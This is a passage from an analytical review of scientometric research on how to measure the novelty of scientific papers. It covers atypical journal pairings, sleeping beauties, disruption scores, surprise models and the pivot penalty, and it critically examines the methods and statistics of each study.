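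Highly novel papers may have a higher average in the 2001 articles because of selection. Scientists seldom publish experiments that fail, whereas an inventor can patent a device before learning whether anyone wants it. If unusual research fails more often before publication, the published papers will overstate how well it does on average. The result also depends on how novelty is measured. Wang and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Azoulay and others that looked for unusual pairs of medical subject headings and found that papers with such pairs received fewer citations. The evidence that novel papers vary more in impact is therefore stronger than the evidence that their average impact is higher or lower.

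### Does the reward repay the researcher?

Whether a scientist should take the risk depends largely on how often novel work fails and goes unpublished. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, a 2013 preprint of a paper published in 2015, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans tried to work out how common those failures would have to be for caution to be the better choice.

They used 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research whose indexers record the chemicals discussed in each article. Two chemicals in the same article count as linked. An article is a "repeat" if all its links have appeared before, "new" if it links known chemicals for the first time, and a "jump" if it introduces a chemical not seen before. This measures novelty by the chemicals studied instead of the works cited.

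Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 per cent of published links were repeats, 12.4 per cent were new links between known chemicals and 1.8 per cent were jumps. These shares hardly changed over the period, although the number of untried links for each known one rose from 22 to 188. Most untried links are presumably worthless, but scientists did not explore a larger share of them as their number grew.

Over the three years after publication, repeat papers averaged 8.38 citations, new papers 11.00 and jump papers 12.90. If an unpublished project counts as zero citations, a project's expected citations are its chance of publication multiplied by the average for published papers of its kind. A new project therefore has at least as many expected citations as a repeat project if its chance of publication is at least 76 per cent (8.38/11.00) of the repeat project's. For a jump project, the minimum is 65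 per cent (8.38/12.90).

If 80 per cent of repeat projects lead to a paper, a new project needs a 61 per cent chance of leading to one to match a repeat's average citations, and a jump needs a 52 per cent chance. If only 40 per cent of jumps lead to a paper, a jump receives 5.2 citations on average, compared with 6.7 for a repeat.

Foster and colleagues conclude that the additional citations do not compensate for the risk, because they think it unlikely that risky projects succeed often enough to break even. They calculated the break-even points from observed citations, but they have no data on actual success rates, so their conclusion is a judgement. A biochemist whose bold idea fails may also get an ordinary paper from the same experiments, and would then lose less than the calculation assumes.

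If chemistry follows the pattern in the 2001 articles, the three-year window is too short to show much of the reward for novel work. A longer window would probably raise the averages for new and jump papers relative to repeats, and so lower the success rates they need. A scientist whose contract ends in three years would not benefit from this, though one who can wait 15 years would.

Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists occasionally take the risk in the hope of fame, even if citations don't make up for it. They collected 241,176 articles that 7,594 winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had published in the 30 years before their award. Prize winners introduced new chemicals more often than other authors did, and they also made more new links within established clusters of related chemicals.

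A list of winners cannot show whether the risk was worth taking, because it leaves out scientists who took equal risks and won nothing. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the winners took more risks, had better judgement or were luckier.

Better rewards for success might not solve the problem. Gross and Bergstrom (2023), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, model a scientific community that can see discoveries but not how hard researchers worked or how much risk they took. A researcher with no results may have tried something difficult or done very little. If the community encourages effort by rewarding only visible results, it also pushes researchers towards projects that reliably produce results.

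### Late citation and late usefulness

A paper with few early citations may not have been useful yet, or it may already be useful to people who have not cited it. Even a reader who recognises the value of a result immediately has to carry out and publish a study before a citation appears. The two cases are easier to tell apart when the delay is extreme.

The bibliometrician Anthony van Raan gave the name "sleeping beauties" to papers that go almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attract attention. Earlier researchers had found few of them, partly because they set arbitrary thresholds for how long a paper must go unnoticed and how many citations must follow. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) avoided thresholds by giving every paper a beauty coefficient, B. To calculate B, they draw a straight line from the paper's citations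 in its year of publication to those in its peak year. For each year up to the peak, they subtract the actual count from the line's value and divide the result by the actual count (or by 1 if the count is zero). They then add up the yearly results.

If a paper's citations rise by the same number each year until they peak, they stay on the line and B is 0. If a paper has no citations from year 0 to year 9 and 20 in year 10, the line rises by two citations a year. The gaps are then 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and B is their sum, 90. B rises with both the length of the sleep and the height of the peak.

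Across 22 million papers, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Delay scores vary continuously, and higher scores are steadily rarer. In the physics data, randomly reshuffling the citations while keeping their order in time produced no score above 30, whereas one real paper from 1951 scored 1,722. It received few citations until 1994, and its citations peaked in 2000. Many of the most extreme cases became important outside the discipline in which they appeared, which matches the role of foreign fields in the 2001 articles.

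One of the top 15 papers, published by the statistician Karl Pearson in 1901, received little attention for more than a century. It set out the geometry behind principal component analysis, a method for summarising data with many variables. The calculations are laborious by hand, so much of the method's usefulness probably came late, once computers had made them routine and large data sets existed.

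In other cases only the scientific citations came late. Van Raan's *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) found that inventors cite sleeping beauties in patents significantly more often than normal papers, and sometimes before scientists notice them. Inventors cited their own papers in only a small minority of cases, so most of this use was not self-promotion. A funder who looked only at citations from other papers would have missed this use.

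The gap between a sleeping beauty's publication and its first patent citation had been shortening in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science, according to *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019). This might mean inventors are finding neglected work sooner.

Neglect is still not a sign of hidden value. Researchers identify sleeping beauties by their waking, and most neglected papers never wake. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) recounts van Raan's earlier finding that, for papers in a deep sleep, the chance of waking falls rapidly as the years pass. Among sleeping beauties, the number of citations received during sleep also did not predict later impact on science or technology.

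### Disruption takes longer

Citation counts also don't measure whether a paper changed the direction of later research. In *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord*, Lin, Evans and Wu compared journal pairings with the disruption score, which is high when later authors cite a paper but not its sources. They found that 61 per cent of highly atypical papers disrupted earlier work instead of developing it, compared with 36 per cent of conventional ones.

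A paper is "highly atypical" here if its median z-score is below zero, which means that most of its pairs are unusual. Only 2.3 per cent of papers meet this definition. Across all papers, the correlation between conventionality and disruption was −0.05, so how conventional a paper's references are barely predicts how disruptive it will be. The link was stronger in computer science and engineering than in biology, chemistry and physics.

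Disruption scores take time to settle. Lin and colleagues found that, among papers from 1970, the scores of those that developed earlier work settled within about five years, while the scores of disruptive papers typically took ten years to reach 80 per cent of their final level. They illustrate this with two Nobel-winning discoveries. The score of Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA rose from 0.2 in its first year to nearly 0.8 after ten years and 0.96 by 2018. The score of David Baltimore's 1970 paper, which showed that genetic information can pass from RNA to DNA, fell to about −0.45 within five years and then barely moved. Baltimore shared a Nobel Prize five years after his paper was published, and Watson and Crick shared one nine years after theirs.

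Baltimore's references were far more conventional, with a median score of 266 compared with 4.8 for the DNA paper. But the DNA paper's median was still above zero, so it would not count as highly atypical. It mixed some very unusual pairs with more ordinary ones.

Lin and colleagues also found that atypical papers tended to have higher beauty coefficients, though the correlation was only 0.08. The coefficient levelled off within a decade for the most conventional papers but was still rising for the most atypical ones, because they kept receiving new bursts of citations.

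Some of the rise in disruption may reflect citation habits rather than changing ideas. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that authors writing soon after a paper appears are likely to cite its sources too, while those writing decades later often cite the paper alone. Atypical papers may also get higher disruption scores because they draw on scattered literatures. A later author in any one field has little reason to cite most of such a paper's sources, whether or not the paper has replaced them.

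## Do these measures capture novelty, or the citing habits of fields?

The journal-pair scores mostly measure how far apart a paper's sources are, which depends heavily on each field's citing habits. The scores are only weakly related to novelty. Biomedical experts tend to call papers with high tail novelty new, but many prize-winning discoveries score no higher than ordinary papers. The best-known finding, that papers mixing familiar and unusual pairs are the most likely to be highly cited, holds for science as a whole but not for every large field.

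### Shuffling across all of science

The null model that Uzzi and colleagues used can replace a physicist's reference with one from any subject, as long as the years match. *Co-citations in context* (Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019) examined how this changes real reference lists. The applied physics papers in its data had one reference classed as genetics and heredity. After one shuffle across the whole Web of Science, they had 1,496. Papers on metabolism went from one philosophy reference to 661.

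Nobody chooses references like this, so the shuffled database is a poor guide to what chance would produce. About 35 per cent of the references in the Web of Science are to the physical sciences, but physical scientists take about 80 per cent of theirs from that area. Suppose they pick at random within each area. In their papers, 64 per cent of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) would then join two physical-science references, whereas the null model predicts 12 per cent (0.35 × 0.35). Citing mostly within their own area would therefore be enough to make pairs within the physical sciences seem five times as common as chance allows, and pairs joining the physical sciences to another area seem about 30 per cent too rare.

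Bradley and colleagues therefore shuffled references only among papers on the same subject, which brought the predicted frequencies of journal pairs much closer to the real ones. In each of nine comparisons, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions was about twice as large, or more, when references were shuffled across all of science. Limiting the shuffling to immunology papers also switched 28.6 per cent of journal pairs in the immunology data between atypical and conventional.

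### One field at a time

The pattern in hit papers changed too. Bradley and colleagues sorted papers into the original study's four groups and counted citations over eight years. The table shows which group had the highest hit rate in 1995.

| Papers | Hits are the top 1% | Hits are the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All of science | High conventionality, high tail novelty | High conventionality, high tail novelty |
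| Immunology | High conventionality, low tail novelty | Tie between the two high-conventionality groups |
| Metabolism | High conventionality, low tail novelty | Tie between the two high-conventionality groups |
| Applied physics | Low conventionality, high tail novelty | Low conventionality, high tail novelty |

In immunology and metabolism, conventional papers did better, and tail novelty had no consistent link with success. In applied physics, tail novelty, but not conventionality, was associated with more hits. Metabolism is a serious exception because it accounts for more than a fifth of the papers in the database.

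The applied physics results are less stable than the table suggests. In 1995, papers with high tail novelty and low conventionality had a top-10-per-cent hit rate of 12.3 per cent, against 10.9 per cent for papers high on both measures. In 1985 and 2005 the order was reversed. The top 1 per cent of applied physics papers in 1995 contains only about 180 papers, too few for a valid test of differences between the four groups. Bradley and colleagues also warn that a null model can fit better than its rival and still describe citing behaviour badly.

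Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans had raised the same worry in 2014, using Scopus, another citation database. They also found that the mixed papers were over-represented among highly cited work, but that discipline and journal had strong effects. They pointed out that the mixed group came first in only 64.4 per cent of the 243 subject categories in the original study. That figure can also support the defence, because luck alone would put any one of the four groups first in about 25 per cent of categories. The tendency is real, but it would still mislead a funder working in one of the other categories.

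Shuffling within a field does not solve the problem of general journals, because Bradley and colleagues still scored pairs by journal. Three general journals supplied 9.4 per cent of all atypical combinations in Boyack and Klavans's data.

### Prize-winning physics

Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020), in *New and atypical combinations*, used the American Physical Society's subject codes in place of journals. They studied 230,854 papers that the society published between 1985 and 2005. At the level of detail they chose, the scheme has 846 codes. They tested both tail novelty and the first-time score that Wang and colleagues devised.

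Tail novelty was nearly the same as interdisciplinarity. It had a correlation of 0.91 with the average distance between the subjects a paper cites, and 0.89 with a broader index of interdisciplinarity. The index multiplies the distance between each pair of subjects by the share of references in each, then adds up the results. The index and tail novelty therefore summarise the same distances, the index by a weighted average and tail novelty by the extreme end. The correlations remained very high when Fontana and colleagues shuffled the references, so they come largely from how the measures are calculated rather than from anything physicists do.

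The first-time score failed in a different way. If it reflects what a paper combines, it should behave quite differently when a program assigns the paper's references at random. In the real data, 12 per cent of papers had a first-time combination, compared with 21 per cent after shuffling. Fontana and colleagues judge the two distributions "extremely close", with a maximum gap of 0.09, against 0.83 for tail novelty. This comparison is weaker than it looks because most papers score zero in both versions, so the distributions were bound to overlap. The gap of 0.09 is the difference between 12 and 21 per cent, which means shuffling nearly doubled the number of novel papers.

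In their other, more damaging test, Fontana and colleagues compared how well first-time scores from real and shuffled reference lists predict papers' actual citations. Scores from the shuffled lists predicted citations at least as well. Shuffling removes any connection with a paper's subject but keeps the number and ages of its references, so features like these may explain part of the link between the score and citations. However, the test covers only physics papers from a single year, and its estimates are imprecise. It also uses hundreds of subject codes, whereas Wang and colleagues used thousands of journals, so there are far fewer combinations that a paper could be the first to make. When Fontana and colleagues used 64 broader codes, no paper from that year had a first-time combination.

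They also checked 61 papers that physicists regard as groundbreaking, which either led to a Nobel Prize or appear on the society's lists of milestones. Their average tail novelty was 0.62 on a scale where higher means more unusual, the same as the average for all papers. Sixteen were in the top fifth for their year, where about 12 would be expected by chance. By the first-time score, 44 of the 61 had no novelty. Only five were in the top fifth on both measures.

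Neither measure gave a top score to the two papers that reported giant magnetoresistance, a large change in a material's electrical resistance in a magnetic field. The discovery led to much smaller hard disks and won the 2007 Nobel Prize in Physics. The papers were new because of what the experimenters observed, which a reference list can't show.

Fontana and colleagues use an analogy from chemistry to make a broader point. Diamond and graphite both consist entirely of carbon and differ only in how the atoms are bonded. Similarly, two papers can draw on identical sources but combine them differently, and any measure based only on the sources would give both papers the same score.

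### What experts call new

A Nobel Prize rewards importance as well as novelty, and few papers win one. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) uses a larger and more ordinary set of papers. It compares the scores of 23,206 papers from 2013 to 2015 with labels from experts at F1000Prime, a service that recommends biomedical papers. The experts attach labels such as "new finding" or "confirmation" to the papers they choose.

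They used a simpler form of tail novelty that needs no shuffling. For each pair of journals in a paper's references, it divides the number of times the two appear together by the number expected if authors paired journals independently. The paper's score is the 10th percentile of these ratios, reversed so that rarer pairs score higher. The table shows how the expected number of labels changes when a paper's score rises by one standard deviation. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

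| Label | Share of papers with the label | Tail novelty | First-time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New finding | 70% | +7% | −4% |
| Interesting hypothesis | 24% | +18% | +2% |
| Technical advance | 15% | +29% | (0%) |
| Novel drug target | 8% | +59% | −4% |
| Confirmation of earlier work | 18% | −13% | (−1%) |
| Negative or null result | 1% | −20% | −5% |

Tail novelty matched the experts' judgments on every label in the table. Papers with more unusual pairs received more of the labels that suggest novelty and fewer of those that do not. The first-time score mostly failed to match the experts' judgments, as did a score based on how many of a paper's keywords were new. Bornmann and colleagues therefore recommend tail novelty and question the first-time score.

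Bornmann and colleagues argue against the first-time score, but they seem to have miscalculated it. The score is a sum of values of 1 minus a cosine similarity. A cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the score cannot be negative, yet the lowest value they report is −152.86. This apparent error may partly explain the score's poor results.

Tail novelty also agrees only slightly with the experts' labels. Even for drug targets, where the agreement is strongest, a model using the score explains less than 3 per cent of the variation in labels. Papers on drug targets may also score highly simply because they cite both basic biology and pharmacology, which would again mean that the score detects a mixture of fields. The experts labelled only papers they had judged worth recommending, so the test doesn't cover unusual papers they passed over.

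Some of the weakness may lie in reference lists. Bornmann and Iman Tahamtan had earlier interviewed researchers who wrote landmark papers in bibliometrics. The researchers traced their ideas to practical problems and conversations with colleagues, and they cited earlier work mainly to place those ideas in the field.

### New ideas from narrow reading

Kaplan and Vakili used topic modelling, which infers subjects from words that tend to occur together, to find which of 2,384 nanotechnology patents started a new topic. The patents that did were more likely to come from search within one domain than from distant or diverse combinations, as Li, Lin and Wu (2025) report in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* This is the opposite of what we would expect if novelty came from unusual combinations. The study measured novelty from the patents' text, so it did not assume that novelty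 and distance are the same thing.

Li and colleagues' example from science is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which introduced the idea of a universal machine that can carry out any computation. Turing cited seven works: four articles by Gödel, Church and Kleene, and three textbooks on mathematics and logic. Anyone working on the foundations of mathematics would have cited much the same list, so the paper would score very low on either measure. Many forgettable papers in logic would score just as low, and nobody could distinguish them from Turing's by their reference lists alone.

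Li and colleagues also compared tail novelty with the disruption score in about 40 million papers from 1965 to 2020. Papers with more unusual tails were less disruptive across fields, periods and team sizes. In the study by Lin, Evans and Wu described in the previous section, highly atypical papers were instead more likely to disrupt earlier work. Two researchers worked on both studies, and they attribute the difference to the choice of statistic. Lin, Evans and Wu classed a paper as atypical if its median pair was unusual, whereas Li and colleagues used the 10th percentile.

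The two results can both be right, since a paper with a few unusual pairs differs from one made up mostly of them. But the length of reference lists complicates the comparison. A long list makes an unusual pair more likely. It also gives later authors more sources they might cite alongside the paper, and each such citation lowers the paper's disruption score.

### Novelty from keywords and text

Newer measures are meant to reflect a paper's content more closely. In *Beyond Pairwise Distance*, Xiang, Welke and colleagues (2026) used Medical Subject Headings, the terms that indexers assign to biomedical papers. They object that earlier scores are calculated from one pair at a time and don't measure how all of a paper's ideas fit together. They place terms that rarely appear together far apart, and score a paper by the length of the shortest route through all its terms.

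Two papers can have the same average distance between their terms but different shortest routes through them. Suppose the first paper has four terms, A, B, C and D. A and B are 1 unit apart, B and C are 3 apart, C and D are 1 apart, and the remaining pairs are 4, 5 and 4 apart. The average distance is 3, and the shortest route is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. In the second paper, which also has four terms, every pair is 3 apart, so the average is still 3, but the shortest route is 9 because no two terms are close neighbours. The new measure counts the second paper as more novel, although a score based on the most distant pair would rank the first higher.

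Xiang and colleagues matched 172 Nobel-winning papers with others from the same journal, year and subfield. Scores based on the average or the most distant pairs did not distinguish the two groups. Models using the best version of the route measure would rank a prize paper above a matched one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For papers that F1000Prime experts had labelled as novel, the figure was about 61%. Part of this advantage comes from the number of terms, because a paper with more terms needs a longer route. When Xiang and colleagues divided by the number of terms, most versions predicted less well.

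A simpler approach from other researchers, which counts new words and new combinations of phrases in a paper's text, worked better for prize papers. The best of these scores reached about 67 in 100 on a slightly smaller set of prize papers, with extra information such as text length, compared with 61 for the best route measure. Xiang and colleagues suggest that prize-winning work often introduces concepts that the official list of headings does not yet contain.

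In *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a large language model, DeepSeek-V3, to identify claims of a new theory, a new method or new results in the introductions of 15,322 Nature Communications articles. Articles that claimed only new results had 43 per cent higher odds of being in the top 1 per cent by citations than articles that claimed all three.

The classification may be too crude to support much more than that. The model placed 98 per cent of the articles in two groups, those with only new results and those with new theory, methods and results. It found only 41 articles with a new method and new results but no new theory, although that is a common kind of paper. Its agreement with the researchers' hand checks of 50 articles was 0.77, where 1 is perfect. It also recorded what authors claim in their introductions, and authors have good reason to claim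 novelty.

The citing habits of fields can distort new measures as easily as old ones. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Novelty Measurement Indicator of Academic Papers*, scored papers by how rarely their references cite one another. Their formula is

novelty = 1 − ∛(2L / (N(N − 1)))

where N is the number of references and L is the number of citation links among them. If ten references have 9 of the 45 possible links, the score is about 0.42. If they have none, it is 1.

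Among 20,184 papers, uncited papers scored highest on average, followed by the top 1 per cent by citations, and papers in Science and Nature scored lowest. Social scientists wrote 43 per cent of the uncited papers but only 4 per cent of those in Science and Nature, and social science papers generally score higher than others. In regressions that controlled for field, year and the number of references, citations no longer had any significant link with the score, so the ranking is weak evidence that scientists ignore their most original colleagues. Liang and colleagues conclude that unusual recombination is neither necessary nor sufficient for novelty.

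### Projects that never became papers

Even a perfect measure of novelty would apply only to published work. Suppose that 100 teams try an ordinary project and 100 try an unusual one. Eighty of the ordinary projects lead to papers, 4 of which become hits. Only 40 of the unusual projects lead to papers, 3 of which become hits. Among the published papers, the hit rate would be 7.5 per cent for unusual work and 5 per cent for ordinary work. But a funder who paid for all 200 projects would get fewer hits from the unusual ones.

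The actual gap in publication rates would not need to be that large. At the original hit rates for highly conventional papers, projects with an unusual tail would produce as many hits per project started as projects without one if they were published 64 per cent as often (5.82/9.11). The adjusted rates for first-time combinations, 14 and 9 in 1,000, give the same threshold. Nobody knows whether the true figure is above or below it.

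Citation data also miss some of the risk, because a failed project that produces no paper is never counted. Including these projects as zeros would widen the spread of results for whichever kind of work fails more often. Editors could also distort the results by accepting an unusual paper only when it is exceptionally good. Published unusual papers would then do well even if unusual research had no advantage.

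Xiang and colleagues note that authors may explore many ideas that never reach the final publication. A team might try a method from a distant field, find that it doesn't work, and publish an ordinary paper with the rest of its results. The project would then count as conventional on every measure. Reading the full text would not help, because it doesn't mention the attempt. Researchers would need a record of each team's original plans to count such cases.

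### No random assignment

None of these studies assigned novelty at random, so able scientists may simply both read widely and write better papers.

A librarian who wants to predict which new papers will attract readers can use a correlation without knowing its cause, but a research director who wants scientists to combine more distant sources needs to know that doing so would improve their work.

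Li and colleagues came closest to an experiment by comparing two versions of 3,382 papers, usually a preprint and the later journal article. Each version had its own citations, so the comparison holds the authors and the topic fixed. When the reference list became more atypical between versions, the disruption score tended to fall. The estimated effect is small. Authors also revise in response to reviewers rather than at random, and the second version appears in a different place, on average two and a half years later. One paper on stock prices went from 18 references to 33 and changed substantially in content. The comparison also concerns changes to a reference list, which an author can make without changing the underlying idea.

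### What survives

The original result holds up as a description of science as a whole. Bradley and colleagues repeated the calculation with a different shuffling program and 1,000 shuffles instead of ten, and the mixed papers again had the highest hit rate. They question what the result means within a field.

Uzzi and colleagues have a partial answer to that criticism. Their regressions allow for differences among subfields, so heavily cited fields with broad reading habits cannot produce the link on their own. But the regressions don't show why a paper has an unusual tail. The z-scores come from shuffling citations across all of science, so the tail may show only that a paper's authors cited work from outside their field, even if that is routine for their topic. This may be acceptable for measuring what is unusual in science as a whole, but measuring what is unusual for an immunologist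 requires the narrower comparison.

Uzzi and colleagues also argue that their score captures something beyond interdisciplinarity, because most journal pairs from different disciplines appear together more often than chance predicts. This is a good argument against simply counting disciplines, but it does not answer Fontana and colleagues, whose indexes measure how far apart the disciplines are and so already treat neighbouring fields as close. In physics, at least, tail novelty largely measures the distance between subjects.

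The finding that novel papers vary more in their impact has held up fairly well. Li and colleagues object that groups with higher averages usually have wider spreads too, so the extra variation may be a by-product of extra citations. But Wang and colleagues had estimated dispersion separately from the average to deal with this. Xiang and colleagues did the same for 22 million biomedical papers from 1980 to 2020, using indexers' terms instead of journals, and found greater dispersion among novel papers with all five of their distance measures. With so many papers, even a very small difference would be statistically significant, so this supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

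None of the scores is accurate enough to judge a single paper. If a measure ranks a Nobel-winning paper above an ordinary one 61 times in 100, a committee using it to choose between two applicants would do little better than by tossing a coin. Averaging the scores over thousands of papers is more reasonable, provided the papers come from the same field.

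## Does crossing into a distant field help or hurt?

Crossing into a distant field produces some very successful papers, but researchers usually have less impact there than in their own field. Shi and Evans (2023) found in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* that papers published furthest from their authors' usual journals were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to become hits. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* that impact falls the further researchers move from their own earlier work. Both findings can be true because the two teams measured different kinds of distance and compared different people.

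### Forecasting next year's papers

Uzzi and colleagues called a pairing unusual if it was rarer than expected by chance. Shi and Evans instead built a model that forecasts what next year's papers will combine, and called a paper surprising if the model had given its combination a low probability. They used 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents.

They treat each paper as a combination of contents and a separate combination of contexts. The contents are the subject keywords assigned to the paper, such as names of diseases, chemicals and methods. The contexts are the journals and conferences it cites.

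The model sorts keywords into hidden groups, which turn out to resemble scientific fields. Each keyword i has a probability θ of belonging to each group d, and a number r for how prominent it is. The expected number of papers with a combination h is

λ(h) = (Σ<sub>d</sub> Π<sub>i in h</sub> θ<sub>id</sub>) × (Π<sub>i in h</sub> r<sub>i</sub>)

The first bracket is the probability that all the keywords belong to the same group, and the second reflects their popularity. The model allows both to drift from year to year. A separate version does the same for journals. Surprise uses only the first bracket:

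surprise(h) = −log Σ<sub>d</sub> Π<sub>i in h</sub> θ<sub>id</sub>

Suppose there are only two groups. Keywords A and B each have a 90 per cent chance of belonging to the first group, and C has a 10 per cent chance. For the pair A and B, the sum is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the surprise is 0.20. For the pair A and C, the sum is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the surprise is 1.71.

To test the model, Shi and Evans fitted it to the papers up to a given year, then compared its scores for one keyword combination from the following year and one random combination of the same size. The real combination scored higher 98% of the time for biomedicine, 97% for physics and 95% for patents. For combinations of journals (or, for patents, technology classes), the figures were 99%, 88% and 83%. The task is easier than it sounds because most random sets of keywords make no sense, so the test does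 not show that the model can predict which of many sensible projects scientists will pursue.

### Surprise and hits

Shi and Evans defined a hit as a paper among the 10 per cent most cited from its year. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising contexts were four times as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising contents were twice as likely. Nearly half the papers that were extreme on both measures were hits.

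Surprise in context and surprise in content are almost uncorrelated. A 1985 paper by Grynkiewicz and colleagues, which introduced fluorescent dyes that bind to calcium, is in the 99th percentile for both. But a 1997 paper on a program for searching protein and DNA databases is in the 97th percentile for context and only the 15th for content. It drew on computing as well as biology to build a tool, and did not report a surprising biological discovery.

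Experts who recommend biomedical papers also seem to distinguish surprising contents from surprising contexts. They tended to label papers with surprising contents as new findings or drug targets, and papers with surprising contexts as controversial, as interesting hypotheses or as technical advances.

The hit rates probably overstate how much surprise improves a paper's chance of becoming a hit. Shi and Evans ranked papers from all of biomedicine together, so a paper in a heavily cited specialty had an advantage. Their formula also tends to give longer lists higher surprise scores, because every θ is at most 1 and adding a journal can never lower the surprise. For example, adding a third keyword with the same probabilities as A and B raises the surprise from 0.20 to 0.31, even though all three belong together. Papers with long reference lists also tend to receive more citations, and the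 published hit rates do not adjust for this.

Nobel-winning papers in physiology or medicine have high content novelty but below-average context novelty, meaning they combine unfamiliar things while citing a familiar set of journals. Shi and Evans suggest that prizes come from disciplinary communities, which undervalue work that crosses their boundaries. Another explanation may be that many great discoveries come from specialists working on their own field's problems. The groundbreaking physics papers in the previous section also had ordinary reference lists.

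### Careers, teams and expeditions

Surprising papers might come from people with unusual backgrounds, from teams of people with different backgrounds, or from people who take their knowledge somewhere new. Shi and Evans measured all three using the journals in which authors had published:

- Career novelty is the surprise of the set of journals in which one author has published, averaged over the paper's authors.
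- Team novelty is the surprise of the pooled set of journals for the whole team.
- Expedition novelty is the average distance between the journals in that pooled set and the journal that published the paper.

A group of physicists with conventional careers who published in a biology journal would score low on the first two measures and high on the third.

The chance of a hit rose gradually with career and team novelty but much faster with expedition novelty. Papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely to be hits as a random paper, which implies a hit rate of about 35 per cent. Expeditions by people with ordinary careers and similar backgrounds were also more likely than usual to succeed. The link was even stronger in physics.

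The bias towards long lists can't explain why expeditions did best, because expedition novelty is an average. The bias favours career and team novelty, which rise with the number of journals people have published in.

Expedition novelty has a different weakness, which is that it can overstate how far an author has moved when they publish in a general journal. The distance between two journals is found by multiplying their θ values for each group, adding up the products, and subtracting the total from 1. If the model spreads a journal evenly over ten groups, its distance from every other journal is 0.9. A specialist who publishes in Nature without leaving their subject might therefore appear to have gone on a long expedition. Papers in such journals are often highly cited, so they could account for part of the 3.5 figure.

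Among patents, expedition novelty had no significant link with hits. Shi and Evans argue that patent examiners, unlike scientific reviewers, do not enforce field boundaries, so inventors cross them routinely and doing so does not set a patent apart. Scientists cite journals similar to the one they are publishing in far more than distant ones, while inventors cite near and distant technologies about equally.

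### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues measured how far researchers' new work departed from their earlier work. For papers, they compared the journals cited in the new paper with those the author had cited before. Across millions of papers and patents, impact fell steeply as this distance grew, and the decline has become steeper over the past five decades.

The penalty appears across fields, career stages, and levels of productivity, collaboration and funding. Large pivots also led to publication less often and drew less on established combinations of earlier knowledge. Researchers who pivot may therefore make unusual combinations without the conventional base associated with the highest hit rates.

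Researchers may change fields because their old line of work is no longer productive, in which case their impact might have fallen anyway. Hill and colleagues partly address this objection by studying unexpected events, including the COVID-19 pandemic, that pushed researchers out of an area or drew them into a new one. They found a penalty in these cases too. Their evidence also supports the explanation that expertise, reputation and professional contacts do not transfer easily from the old field.

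An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the benefits of pivoting were under-explored. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields and raised the timing of rewards as another possible explanation for the penalty. If pivots are recognised late, as highly novel papers are, early citation counts will exaggerate the penalty.

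Another study that compared researchers with themselves over time supports the same conclusion. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that when a biomedical researcher's specialisation rose by one standard deviation, the impact of their papers rose by 25.7 per cent. This gain shrank as careers went on, but specialising was not harmful at any stage observed.

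### How both can hold

Shi and Evans compare a paper with other people's papers, whereas Hill and colleagues measure how far a paper is from the researcher's own earlier work. If strong researchers are more likely to attempt work in distant fields, or to get it published, such work will look successful even when every researcher does better in their own field. The numbers in this table are invented.

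| Researchers | Papers at home | Hits at home | Papers in a distant field | Hits in a distant field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 40 (40%) | 90 | 27 (30%) |
| Ordinary | 900 | 72 (8%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 112 (11%) | 110 | 28 (25%) |

Both groups are less likely to write a hit when they leave their home field, yet overall, papers in a distant field are more than twice as likely to be hits. An editor predicting which published papers will be widely read could reasonably use the bottom row. A researcher deciding whether to move should use the row for people like them, and the pivot penalty is closer to that comparison.

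The two studies also measure different kinds of move, since an expedition is a move to a new audience and a pivot is a move to new sources. A physicist who applies a familiar technique to a problem in biology, cites mostly physics and publishes in a biology journal would make a long expedition but a fairly small pivot. A physicist who gave up the technique and tried to master a new biological literature would make a large pivot. The first physicist might well do better, because the technique still gives them an advantage over the biologists. Neither team tested this directly, and many moves will be long by both measures.

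The omission of unpublished attempts is a weaker explanation for the disagreement. Shi and Evans studied only papers that had passed peer review, and they suspect that the success of surprising work depends on the scepticism it must first survive. But Hill and colleagues also found lower impact among published work, so this filter cannot explain the opposite results. Leaving out unpublished attempts does mean that the expedition figure overstates how well expeditions do, and that the penalty for attempting a pivot is probably larger than citations alone suggest.

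A newcomer who joins insiders might avoid some of the penalty, because the insiders know which problems matter and how to present the results. Team papers have higher tail novelty and are no less conventional, which fits this idea. Expedition novelty is a poor test of it, because the measure averages over every journal in which any author has published. Suppose a team's outsiders have published in nine journals, each at a distance of 0.82 from the journal they are now writing for. Adding an insider with one journal at a distance of 0.18 lowers the average only to 0.76, so the paper would still count as a long expedition even if the insider had made it possible.

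The best evidence on insiders comes from graduate admissions. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) found that applicants changing field were less likely to be admitted, but the penalty was about three quarters smaller if one of their recommenders worked in the target field. This difference was statistically significant on two of the three measures of distance but not on the main one. The study examines how committees judge applicants, so it provides little evidence about how well those applicants would do in research. Hill and colleagues found a pivot penalty across different kinds of collaboration, so collaborating is unlikely to remove it completely.

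### Do papers that draw on distant fields do better?

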